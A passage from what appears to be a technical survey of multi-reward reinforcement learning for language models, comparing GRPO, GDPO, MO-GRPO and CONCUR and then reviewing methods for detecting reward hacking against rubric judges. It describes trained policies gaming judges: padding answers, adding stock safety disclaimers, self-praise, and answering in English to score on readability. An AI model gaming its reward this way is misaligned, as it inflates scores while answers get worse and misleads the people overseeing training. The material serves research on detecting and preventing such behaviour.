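|---|---|---|
| 0 or 16 | 0 | no effect |
| 1 or 15 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 4 or 12 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 1.9 |

Suppose the fever rubric gives emergency advice a weight of 2 and feeding advice a weight of 1. Eight of 16 answers contain the emergency advice and only one contains the feeding advice. The effective weights are then 3.9 and 4.0, so an answer with only the feeding advice ranks above one with only the emergency advice.

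The change in weights can also help. Suppose the declared weights are equal, one answer in 16 gives the emergency advice, half meet the feeding criterion, and half meet the warning-signs criterion. Answer C then ranks above answer B, as the expert wants, because 4.0 is slightly more than twice 1.94. This lasts only until the policy has learned to give emergency advice more often.

With graded scores, GDPO can reverse the order of the declared totals even when a group contains only two kinds of response. Each component's spread is then proportional to the gap between the two kinds, so dividing by the spread removes the size of the gap and leaves only its direction. Suppose three components have equal weights. A careful answer scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.50 on both style and tone, and a careless one scores 0.2 on accuracy and 0.51 on the other two. The declared totals are 1.90 and 1.22, but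 GDPO gives the careless answer the higher advantage because it scores higher on two of the three components. A policy that wrote only these two answers would move towards the careless one even with a perfect judge. With yes-or-no verdicts, every nonzero gap has size 1, so a reversal requires at least three kinds of response in the group.

### Why GDPO standardises each component

Liu and colleagues object to the size of the advantages GRPO assigns, not their order. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the second gap is twice as large. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 for totals of 0 and 2.

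Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO produces a signal in some groups where every total is the same. In their example, two responses meet only the first criterion and a third meets only the second. With equal weights, the claim is wrong for this example, because when two scores always add up to the same number, their standardised versions are exact opposites and cancel. With three or more components, GDPO can separate responses whose declared totals tie, but it does so by favouring those that met a rarer criterion.

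The first experiment trained models to call software tools. One reward scored the format as 0 or 1, and the other scored the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3. The results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

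GDPO did better than GRPO, though with a 3-billion-parameter model the lead shrank to 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format. The failure without dividing by the group's spread probably comes from the difference in scale between the two rewards. When responses in a group differ only in format, their rewards differ by at most 1, while differences in correctness can reach 6. The division gives both kinds of group equally large advantages, which keeps correctness from dominating the updates.

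### When a smaller weight makes no difference

The second experiment in *GDPO* rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and, separately, answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Length was much easier to learn than correctness. With both GRPO and GDPO, models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model had 55.4% accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, and 85.6% of its answers were over the limit. After training with GRPO, its accuracy was 50.2% and 2.1% of its answers were over the limit. With GDPO, the figures were 53.1% and 0.2%. All three models tested were less accurate on AIME after training than before, whichever algorithm was used.

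When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share. They conclude that a model tends to maximise the easier reward first, whatever the weights.

If all the responses in a GRPO group are correct, or all are wrong, their total rewards differ only because of length. The weight on length then multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage and cancels, so a weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. Under GDPO, the weight still affects the advantages in such groups, but length alone determines how the responses rank.

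Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only for correct answers, so the model was no longer trained toward brevity on groups of wrong answers. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.7% on AIME, above its starting accuracy, and 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit. With GRPO, it reached 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers exceeded the limit. Lowering the weight on length under this gated reward also steadily increased the share of long answers, as a designer would expect.

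### Influence under GRPO, and what MO-GRPO changes

GRPO preserves the declared ranking of the responses. A criterion's influence on that ranking is roughly its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores, so even a criterion with a high weight has no effect if all the responses score the same on it.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Under GRPO, if the rewards are uncorrelated, this equals the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on training. MO-GRPO standardises each reward before adding them, as GDPO later did, but doesn't then standardise the total across the batch as GDPO does. With K uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage,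 or 0.71 when there are two.

According to the paper, MO-GRPO preserves the order of preferences, meaning that the ranking stays the same when a reward is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added to it. The ranking may still disagree with the declared sum. The property also erases any weights that a designer has built into the rewards, since tripling a safety reward before standardising it changes nothing. GDPO avoids this by applying the weights after standardising.

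Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained models' translations with those from the untrained models. In the table, the "Sum" column shows the total of the two rewards.

| Model | Algorithm | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
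| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 88.8% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

GRPO achieved a higher total on the declared reward than MO-GRPO with all three models but produced worse translations, so that reward was a poor guide to translation quality. In one case, the Llama model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO helped because readability happened to vary more than accuracy, so dividing each score by its spread lowered readability's effective weight. If accuracy had varied more, the same division would have shifted weight towards readability.

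### When every answer is correct

A standardised component can be most disruptive when the main criterion no longer distinguishes between the responses. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight responses, a yes-or-no correctness reward and a length reward. Both rewards have weight 1, and wrong answers get no length reward.

In the first group all eight answers are correct, and one scores 0.01 lower than the others on length. It is 0.01 × 7/8 below the group's mean, and the spread is 0.01/√8, so its standardised score is

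−(0.01 × 7/8) / (0.01/√8) = −7/√8 ≈ −2.47

The 0.01 cancels, so a difference of 0.5 would give the same result. Correctness adds nothing because every response ties on it.

In the second group, four answers are correct with full scores for length, and four are wrong. Both components have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(2/7), so after normalisation each wrong answer scores −0.94 on each component and −1.87 in total. A correct answer that is slightly too long in the first group therefore receives a larger penalty than a wrong answer in the second. In the length reward that Leng and colleagues use, an answer 10% longer than the reference length loses 0.01.

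GRPO also gives the long answer −2.47, but it gives each wrong answer only −0.94, because it standardises the total once instead of adding two standardised scores. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the long answer gets about −0.009 and each wrong answer about −1. All three methods rank the answers within each group correctly, so preserving the order doesn't prevent a long answer from being penalised more than a wrong one.

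*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that a response slightly better than seven equal ones also gets an advantage of 2.47, however small the difference. If the difference is noise, that advantage goes to a random response. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch instead gives small differences small advantages. The choice of spread matters much less for a single yes-or-no reward, because in a group of eight with both successes and failures, the group's spread is between 0.354 and 0.535.

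As a policy improves, groups with only correct answers become common. In the later stages of a training run that Niu and colleagues examined, fewer than 40% of groups still contained both correct and incorrect answers. To address this, they limit how negative a correct answer's advantage can be and how positive an incorrect answer's can be.

### How gated rewards affected a mixed training run

The rest of *CONCUR* tests how much this matters. Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT on equal shares of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. Each task had a primary reward that measured success:

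- For mathematics, whether the answer was correct.
- For code, the share of unit tests passed.
- For instruction following, a weighted share of criteria checked by a program.
- For writing, a weighted share of rubric criteria checked by a judge model.

Every task also had a length reward, which fell to zero at twice a reference length, and writing had an additional score from a reward model. A response kept these secondary scores if it scored at least 0.5 on the primary reward. Otherwise, each secondary score was capped at the primary score. Instruction following also had one judged criterion that was exempt from this rule. All the declared weights were 1, and training used no KL penalty.

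The team first compared GDPO with a run in which all the gated rewards had weight 0. On Qwen3-4B-Base, dropping these rewards raised the average mathematics score by 7.9 points, from 41.3 to 49.2, and lowered the writing score by 5.3, from 62.3 to 57.0. The other two models gained 8.9 and 9.2 points in mathematics and lost 4.6 and 8.7 in writing.

Leng and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting each secondary reward's squared standardised scores into parts. One part comes from responses that score lower on the primary reward but higher on the secondary, so it contradicts the primary. Late in training on writing, this part made up 60% of the total for the length reward and 51% for the reward model's score. A secondary reward unrelated to the primary would be expected to have a share of 75%, so both had become fairly close to unrelated. Another part comes only from differences between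 responses that already have full marks on the primary. In mathematics, this part made up 19% of the total, and none of the total contradicted the primary, because the gate gives every wrong answer zero.

### The projection step by step

CONCUR keeps GDPO's formula but adjusts the gated rewards' standardised scores before adding them up. It replaces them with the closest scores, by squared distance, that never rank a response above one with a higher primary reward. The default form, CONCUR-T, also gives equal scores to all responses with full marks on the primary reward.

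In an invented example, a group of four writing responses has primary scores of 0.6, 0.7, 1 and 1, and standardised length scores of −0.5, −1.0, 0.2 and 1.3.

1. The last two responses have full marks, so each gets the average of their length scores, 0.75.
2. The algorithm sorts the responses by primary score and looks for neighbours in the wrong order. The second response has a higher primary than the first but a lower length score, so both get their average, −0.75.
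3. The algorithm repeats this until no neighbours are in the wrong order. Here the scores are already −0.75, −0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, so it stops.
4. It adds these scores to the other components at the declared weights, without standardising them again, and then standardises the sums over the batch as GDPO does.

If all the weights are positive and the primary component gates every other component, a response that scores higher on the primary component always ranks higher overall. In instruction following, one criterion is outside the gate and can still break this order. For mathematics, the result is close to dropping the length reward. Before the batch step, a group with both correct and wrong answers gets the advantages it would have without that reward, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2. A group with only correct answers gets advantages of zero.

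This guarantee applies to the primary component, not the declared sum. When the only other component is length, a response that scores 0.70 on the primary and 1 on length has a higher declared total than one that scores 0.71 and 0.5, but CONCUR ranks the second higher. In effect, it replaces the declared weights with a strict priority inside each group. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for a designer who would accept a small loss on the primary for a large gain elsewhere.

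A second version, CONCUR-A, lets a secondary reward distinguish between responses with full marks if the secondary reward has agreed with the primary more often than contradicted it among the other passing responses.

### Results against seven other algorithms

The table gives averages over 15 benchmarks. All the methods in it used the same rewards and declared weights, except the run without gated rewards.

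| Method | What it does | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | standardises the total | 54.7 | 57.9 | 55.3 |
| GDPO | standardises each component | 54.3 | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| GD²PO | drops responses whose components conflict | 54.1 | 57.4 | 55.7 |
| GEOMA | combines components by a bargaining formula | 53.8 | 56.7 | 52.9 |
| SAW | adjusts weights to each component's relative variation | 54.2 | 58.0 | 54.5 |
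| MT-GRPO | gives weaker tasks more weight | 53.1 | 57.2 | 56.7 |
| PAPO | standardises secondary rewards among passing responses | 52.6 | 55.8 | 52.4 |
| GDPO without gated rewards | sets their weights to 0 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
| CONCUR-T | applies both constraints | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.1 |
| CONCUR-A | sometimes lifts the second constraint | 58.8 | 63.2 | 59.4 |

Both versions of CONCUR beat every other method on average. GDPO beat GRPO with only one of the three models, so the advantage reported in the GDPO paper didn't carry over to this mixture.

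When the constraints were removed one at a time, the order constraint alone raised writing scores by at least 4.5 points over GDPO on every model but left mathematics scores roughly unchanged. Adding the constraint that full marks receive equal scores raised mathematics by at least 6.6 points. Halving the weights of the gated rewards was a poor substitute, because on Qwen3-4B-Base it produced about a quarter of the mathematics gain from dropping those rewards and about two-thirds of the writing loss.

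There are reasons to discount some of the improvement. The same judge was used in training and to score the writing benchmarks. With a judge from another model family, CONCUR-T's lead over GDPO on writing fell from 6.3 points to 2.2 on Qwen3-4B, and from 2.9 to 0.9 on OLMo. On OLMo, dropping the gated rewards gave better results in mathematics and code than either version of CONCUR. The evidence also comes from a single mixture of tasks.

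The mathematics benchmarks measure only accuracy. In training, the length scores of correct mathematics answers fell under CONCUR, which means that more of them ran over the reference length. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore came with a loss of brevity. That loss matters if the designers wanted short answers for their own sake, but not if they added the length reward only to prevent rambling.

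### Choosing weights and deciding what to log

The choice between GRPO and GDPO should depend on what the designer means by a weight. If a weight of 2 means that meeting one criterion is worth missing two others of weight 1, the trainer should add the criteria before any standardising, as GRPO does. GDPO suits a designer who wants each component to have a set share of influence, whatever its units. Its trade-offs change as the policy changes, so there is no fixed reward whose optimum the designer can check on paper.

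The trainer already has the data needed to see which weights it is really using. For each type of task, it is worth logging:

- each component's spread within groups, with the weight times the spread for GRPO and the weight divided by the spread for GDPO;
- the share of groups in which all responses tie on the main criterion but differ on something else;
- how often the advantages reverse the order of the declared reward;
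- the correlation between the advantages and the main criterion. On writing, Leng and colleagues found that a closely related measure was at most 0.76 late in training under GDPO and at least 0.92 under CONCUR.

Penalties that are zero unless something goes wrong need separate treatment. In the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), standardising each reward term gave such penalties as much influence as the terms they were meant to protect. The revised method leaves the penalties unstandardised, sets a minimum for the spread, limits extreme scores, and blends the result with the ordinary advantage. The report also warns about rescaling weights to add up to one, which cut the effective weight of formulas by a factor of four when they were moved into their own term.

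*PersonalPlan* (2026), on planning programming lessons, sets a component's standardised score to zero if the spread of its scores is below a threshold, which prevents the 0.01 problem. It also leaves the hard penalty unstandardised. This is meant to preserve the penalty's size even when every response in a group is invalid, but the GRPO step that follows subtracts any penalty the whole group shares.

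Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes sense when the reward components already share a scale and a given difference in reward matters equally on every prompt. A weighted share of yes-or-no criteria often meets both conditions. Without the division, small differences in reward stay small, and lowering the weight on length reduces its influence even when all the answers are correct.

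Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. For a single yes-or-no reward and large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a prompt. A small improvement in p therefore has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. For example, going from 5% to 7% counts for more than going from 50% to 54%. A policy that solves every prompt is still optimal, but a model that can improve on one prompt only by getting worse on another may end up with a different policy than under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division and maximises the average success rate.

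Dividing by the spread can also change where training settles when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates this effect for a bonus that encourages diverse answers. The division shifted the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the calculated values.

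Dropping the division is risky when the components have very different ranges, as in the tool-calling experiment where the model never learned the format. A designer can instead divide each component by a constant measured before training, which puts the components on similar scales and keeps the weights fixed throughout. Rescaling doesn't correct for a component that shouldn't affect the ranking at all. In *CONCUR*, GRPO without the division still scored more than six points lower in mathematics than GDPO without the gated rewards, because it continued to reward shorter answers among the correct ones.

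## Detecting that training has moved away from the original objective

Effective weights show what the algorithm is rewarding, but not whether the answers are getting better. Measuring that requires scores that training doesn't use. The easiest to obtain come from stronger judges applying the same rubric. Scores on criteria kept out of training take more preparation. Comparisons by judges or people who see no rubric come closest to measuring the original objective, but they give the least information about the cause of a problem.

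### The training score

The training score is the average reward given by the judge used in training. If it stays flat, too many groups may be tied, or there may be a gate that no response passes. If it rises, the answers may be improving, or the policy may only be learning what the judge rewards. Even if the judge is accurate, the answers can get worse while the score rises, as when a policy switches from answer C to answer D in the fever example.

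Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics for 600 steps. The model earned an average of 98.0% of the available reward over the last 200 steps, but its score on a separate medical test, graded by a stronger judge, had peaked around step 240 and then declined.

### The same criteria, scored by stronger judges

Developers can save responses at regular checkpoints and have stronger judges score them using the same criteria and weights. Any difference from the training score is then due to the change of judge. The stronger judges should come from different model families than the training judge, because related models may make the same mistakes.

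Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed study of this kind, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 scientific ones. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, scored the results.

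Every 25 steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. It then calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. The paper calls this share the exploitation rate.

| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel on the starting model | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
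| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's rubric score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about the middle of training and then slipped to 0.36, while the training score kept rising. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in the exploitation rate.

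The exploitation rate can also rise when the policy isn't exploiting the judge more than before. Suppose one checkpoint brings eight genuine new credits and four mistaken ones, a rate of 33%. If learning slows and the next brings two genuine credits and four mistaken ones, the rate is 67%. The rate is therefore best read with the panel's score.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with about 3,200 expert labels each in medicine and science. Panel members had macro F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members. When it disagrees with the panel, the panel isn't clearly right, so some of the 15–28% of credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved. Also, the answers the experts labelled came from older GPT-4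 models, not from a policy trained to satisfy a judge.

The team sorted 53,447 rejected credits by the kind of mistake. The examples here apply its categories to the fever rubric.

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement. It might pass "gives advice on feeding and fluids" when an answer covers only feeding.
- In 34.6%, it credited something the answer never stated. It might pass C1 because the answer calls the fever serious, though it never tells the parent to seek care.
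- In 29.4%, it accepted a related point instead of the required one. It might pass "explains how to take the baby's temperature" because the answer says what temperature counts as a fever.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. More precise criteria should therefore help with strong judges as well as weak ones.

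No panel can find a requirement that the rubric omits, so answer D would still get full marks.

### A measure that needs no judge

Running three large models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It takes four steps:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each test prompt.
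2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these responses with the rubric present.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same responses.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence between the two kinds of answer, adjusted for length.

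The measure is useful only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, far above the policy's ordinary answers.

Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training score showed no sign that training should stop. But the practical benefit was small. In medical runs with three model sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below the best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below when stopping at the highest training score.

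Measuring the gap can't detect a bad rubric, because the target is answers written to the rubric. A policy that learned to write answer D would close the gap.

### Criteria kept out of training

A team can withhold some criteria from the reward and check whether the policy meets them anyway. If the score on the rewarded criteria rises while the score on the withheld ones falls, the policy has probably learned to satisfy particular criteria in ways that make it do worse on the rest.

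Near-duplicate criteria can spoil this test. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways and the team withholds 30% of criteria at random, it withholds all three versions only 2.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their training method, which leaves a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each step. One variant of the method drops similar criteria together, and a team should group criteria the same way when choosing which to withhold.

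Another option is to test the policy on new prompts with rubrics from a different source. This is easier when a benchmark already exists, but a low score may then mean only that the policy's new skills don't transfer. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports a quarter, but its table gives 19%). With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

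Yang and colleagues trained on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested on different rubrics from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same test answers. On HealthBench-Hard, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

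Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a fixed bias can't explain the fall in scores, because adding a constant to every score would shift the curve without making it fall. This rules out a judge that is equally harsh at every checkpoint, but not one that penalizes long answers, because the penalty would increase as the policy's answers grew longer. They acknowledge that the test can't exclude errors that change with the policy, so they also examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini over-credited and how the policy's writing changed. They found that its answers became more uniform and template-like.

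A lower score on the withheld criteria doesn't show what went wrong. The judge may have been wrong about the trained criteria, or the policy may have met them and neglected everything else. Scoring the trained criteria with the stronger judge as well can show which happened. If neither set of criteria covers a requirement, such as putting the emergency advice first, both scores can rise while the answers get worse.

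### Comparisons without the rubric

Someone has to judge the whole answer to find requirements missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models compare two answers to each of 500 medical prompts, one from the starting model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

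| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A weak judge can't be the whole explanation, since the same models gave both sets of verdicts. A better training judge did reduce the damage, with the drop in overall rating shrinking from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. (The 0.95 and the table's 1.02 come from different evaluations of the same medical run.) Even in the science run with the strong judge, which came closest to parity, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons overall.

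However, the judges who saw no rubric still had a prompt that listed the five qualities in the table, with instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These are sensible requirements for medical advice, but they penalise the long answers that training encouraged. The margin might have been smaller if the judges had been told to value thoroughness. No physicians compared the whole answers, so the study shows only that the rubric and these instructions favour different models. A blind comparison by experts would be stronger evidence about the original objective.

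Comparing answers without the rubric can't show whether the rubric is missing a criterion or combines good criteria badly, since either flaw can raise the reward of a worse answer.

### What the rubrics left out

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward what an answer includes and give little weight to what it should avoid. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

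The next table shows how often answers met each type of criterion before and after training with the strong judge. The last column gives each type's contribution to the total gain of 13.5 points, calculated by multiplying the change by the type's share of the weight.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
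| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
| Avoids unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

The whole gain comes from criteria that reward a response for including something. Criteria for safety disclaimers carry 8.4% of the weight but contribute more than a fifth of the gain, probably because a standard sentence can satisfy many of them.

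Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the team compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), make more factual claims (0.44) and make more false claims (0.20). Meeting more criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false, so longer answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

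The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Each configuration had one training run. Adding prohibitions or giving existing ones more weight would have tested the explanation directly, but no run did either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the pattern to the weighted sum.

The smaller decline on HealthBench prompts, from 4.64 to 4.41 overall, is also inconclusive. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker pattern to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, 22.5% of which, by weight, concern things a response should avoid. But the policy was never trained on those criteria, so they can't have constrained its behavior.

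Finding such a gap also leaves the rubric unchanged. *RubricArmor* (2026) criticizes existing work on reward hacking for this and proposes repairing rubrics before training starts.

### Dating the start of reward hacking

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, so nobody can say whether a detector raised the alarm at the right time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this by planting a known bias in the reward. Their system, CHERRL, computes

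reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

A second judge sets the bonus to 1 if it finds a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The features concern wording, tone, layout or self-praise, and none makes an answer better. Eight runs with a 4-billion-parameter model each had one planted bias. Four runs used instruction-following prompts and four used health prompts. Reward hacking appeared in six runs. In the other two, the favoured feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover in time.

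To estimate when hacking began, the team tracked the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where both exceeded set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result, which ranged from step 68 to step 478 across the six runs. In four runs, the 12 results lay within 14 steps of one another. In a run where the feature spread gradually, they covered 142 steps, so a single starting step means little for that run.

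The policy exploited a bias sooner if the favoured feature was already more common in good answers early in training. This result is tentative because there were only three hacked runs for each set of prompts, but it is plausible, since training on the real criteria would also reinforce such a feature.

An outside test can also miss the problem, because its judge may share the bias even without seeing the rubric. In these runs, training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the hacked runs ended between 36.1 and 44.4. But one run that learned self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, above the 8.5 of the run without a planted bias, even though its score on an instruction-following test was almost ten points lower.

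Wang and colleagues then built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent. It receives the training prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, measures how common the change is, and searches between checkpoints to find when it began. The table shows the sum of each method's errors across the runs in which it raised an alarm.

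| Detector | Hacked runs missed | Total error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 of 6 | 120 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 6 | 167 |
| General coding agent, four different models | 0 of 6 | 198–420 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees the score | 3 of 6 | 300 |

The best version was off by 20 steps on average, and the run with the gradual start accounted for 82 of its 120 total steps of error. The fixed monitors examined three answers at each of 16 steps without comparing answers across steps. Seeing the score didn't help them, which suggests that comparing answers over time matters more than seeing the score.

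These detectors were tested only on the six runs where reward hacking occurred, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. They also used complete logs after training had finished, which is easier than warning a team during a run. The version using Qwen3.5-397B dated one case of self-praise to within a step but misidentified it as a formatting template, so someone still has to read the answers before changing the reward.

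### When the reading of a criterion changes

Some systems update the judge during training, so the same criterion can come to mean something different. Shan and Shao propose measuring this on a fixed set of reference answers:

drift = 1 − correlation between the judge's current scores and its original scores

Suppose the judge originally passes 50 of 100 reference answers on C1. Later it fails ten of those and passes ten that it used to fail. The correlation is 0.6 and the drift is 0.4. Shan and Shao suggest setting an alarm level from the initial results, then regenerating the rubric or asking people to review it when drift crosses that level. They say nobody has yet validated the measure empirically.

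The formula also misses two of the three causes of drift they list: changes in the policy's answers, and the policy learning to satisfy a criterion's wording but not its purpose. It detects only the third, changes in the judge. If the judge is frozen, its scores for the reference answers vary only randomly, so the measured drift stays near zero whatever the policy does. To catch the other two causes, a team would have to add recent answers from the policy and compare the judge's verdicts on them with those of experts or a fixed, stronger judge.

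Correlation also misses a uniform change in scores. If the judge adds 0.2 to every score, the measured drift is zero. This is harmless under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, but it can change which responses pass a gate with a fixed pass mark.

### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely fault | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Training score rises, but stronger judges' scores on the same criteria don't | The training judge credits criteria wrongly | Have experts grade a sample of the disputed verdicts |
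| Stronger judges confirm the gain, but scores on withheld criteria fall | The policy neglects whatever the reward leaves out | Add some withheld criteria to the reward and keep others back |
| All rubric scores rise, but judges without the rubric prefer the starting model | A requirement is missing, or the aggregation is wrong | Get blind expert comparisons with reasons, then change only the aggregation |
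| High-scoring answers increasingly share a phrase or layout | The judge favours an irrelevant feature | Remove the feature and score the same answers again |
| The judge's scores for fixed answers change | The judge has changed | Compare the old and new judges with expert labels |

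## Testing whether the method of combination is the cause

When rubric scores rise but answers get worse, a designer has to decide whether to write new criteria or combine the existing ones differently. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose judges preferred the untrained model when they saw no rubric, attribute the problem to requirements that rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces it to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for one missed decision with many easy items. To test these explanations, an experiment can keep the wording of every criterion and change only the rule that combines them. If the answers then improve, missing criteria can't be the only cause.

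### One set of criteria, several rewards

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 300 steps, using 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The main runs had no KL penalty. The medical prompts came from RubricHub, a public collection whose rubrics usually have 20 to 30 criteria. Doubao-mini judged responses during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the trained models. The paper ran each main configuration three times with different random seeds to show how much the results vary by chance.

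The team measured two scores, both using HealthBench criteria that were not used in training. Rubric coverage, the score developers usually publish, is based on the criteria for each individual conversation. Appropriateness is based on the physicians' consensus criteria, which are used to judge whether the answer gets the decision right for this user. One of these criteria is whether an emergency referral is clear.

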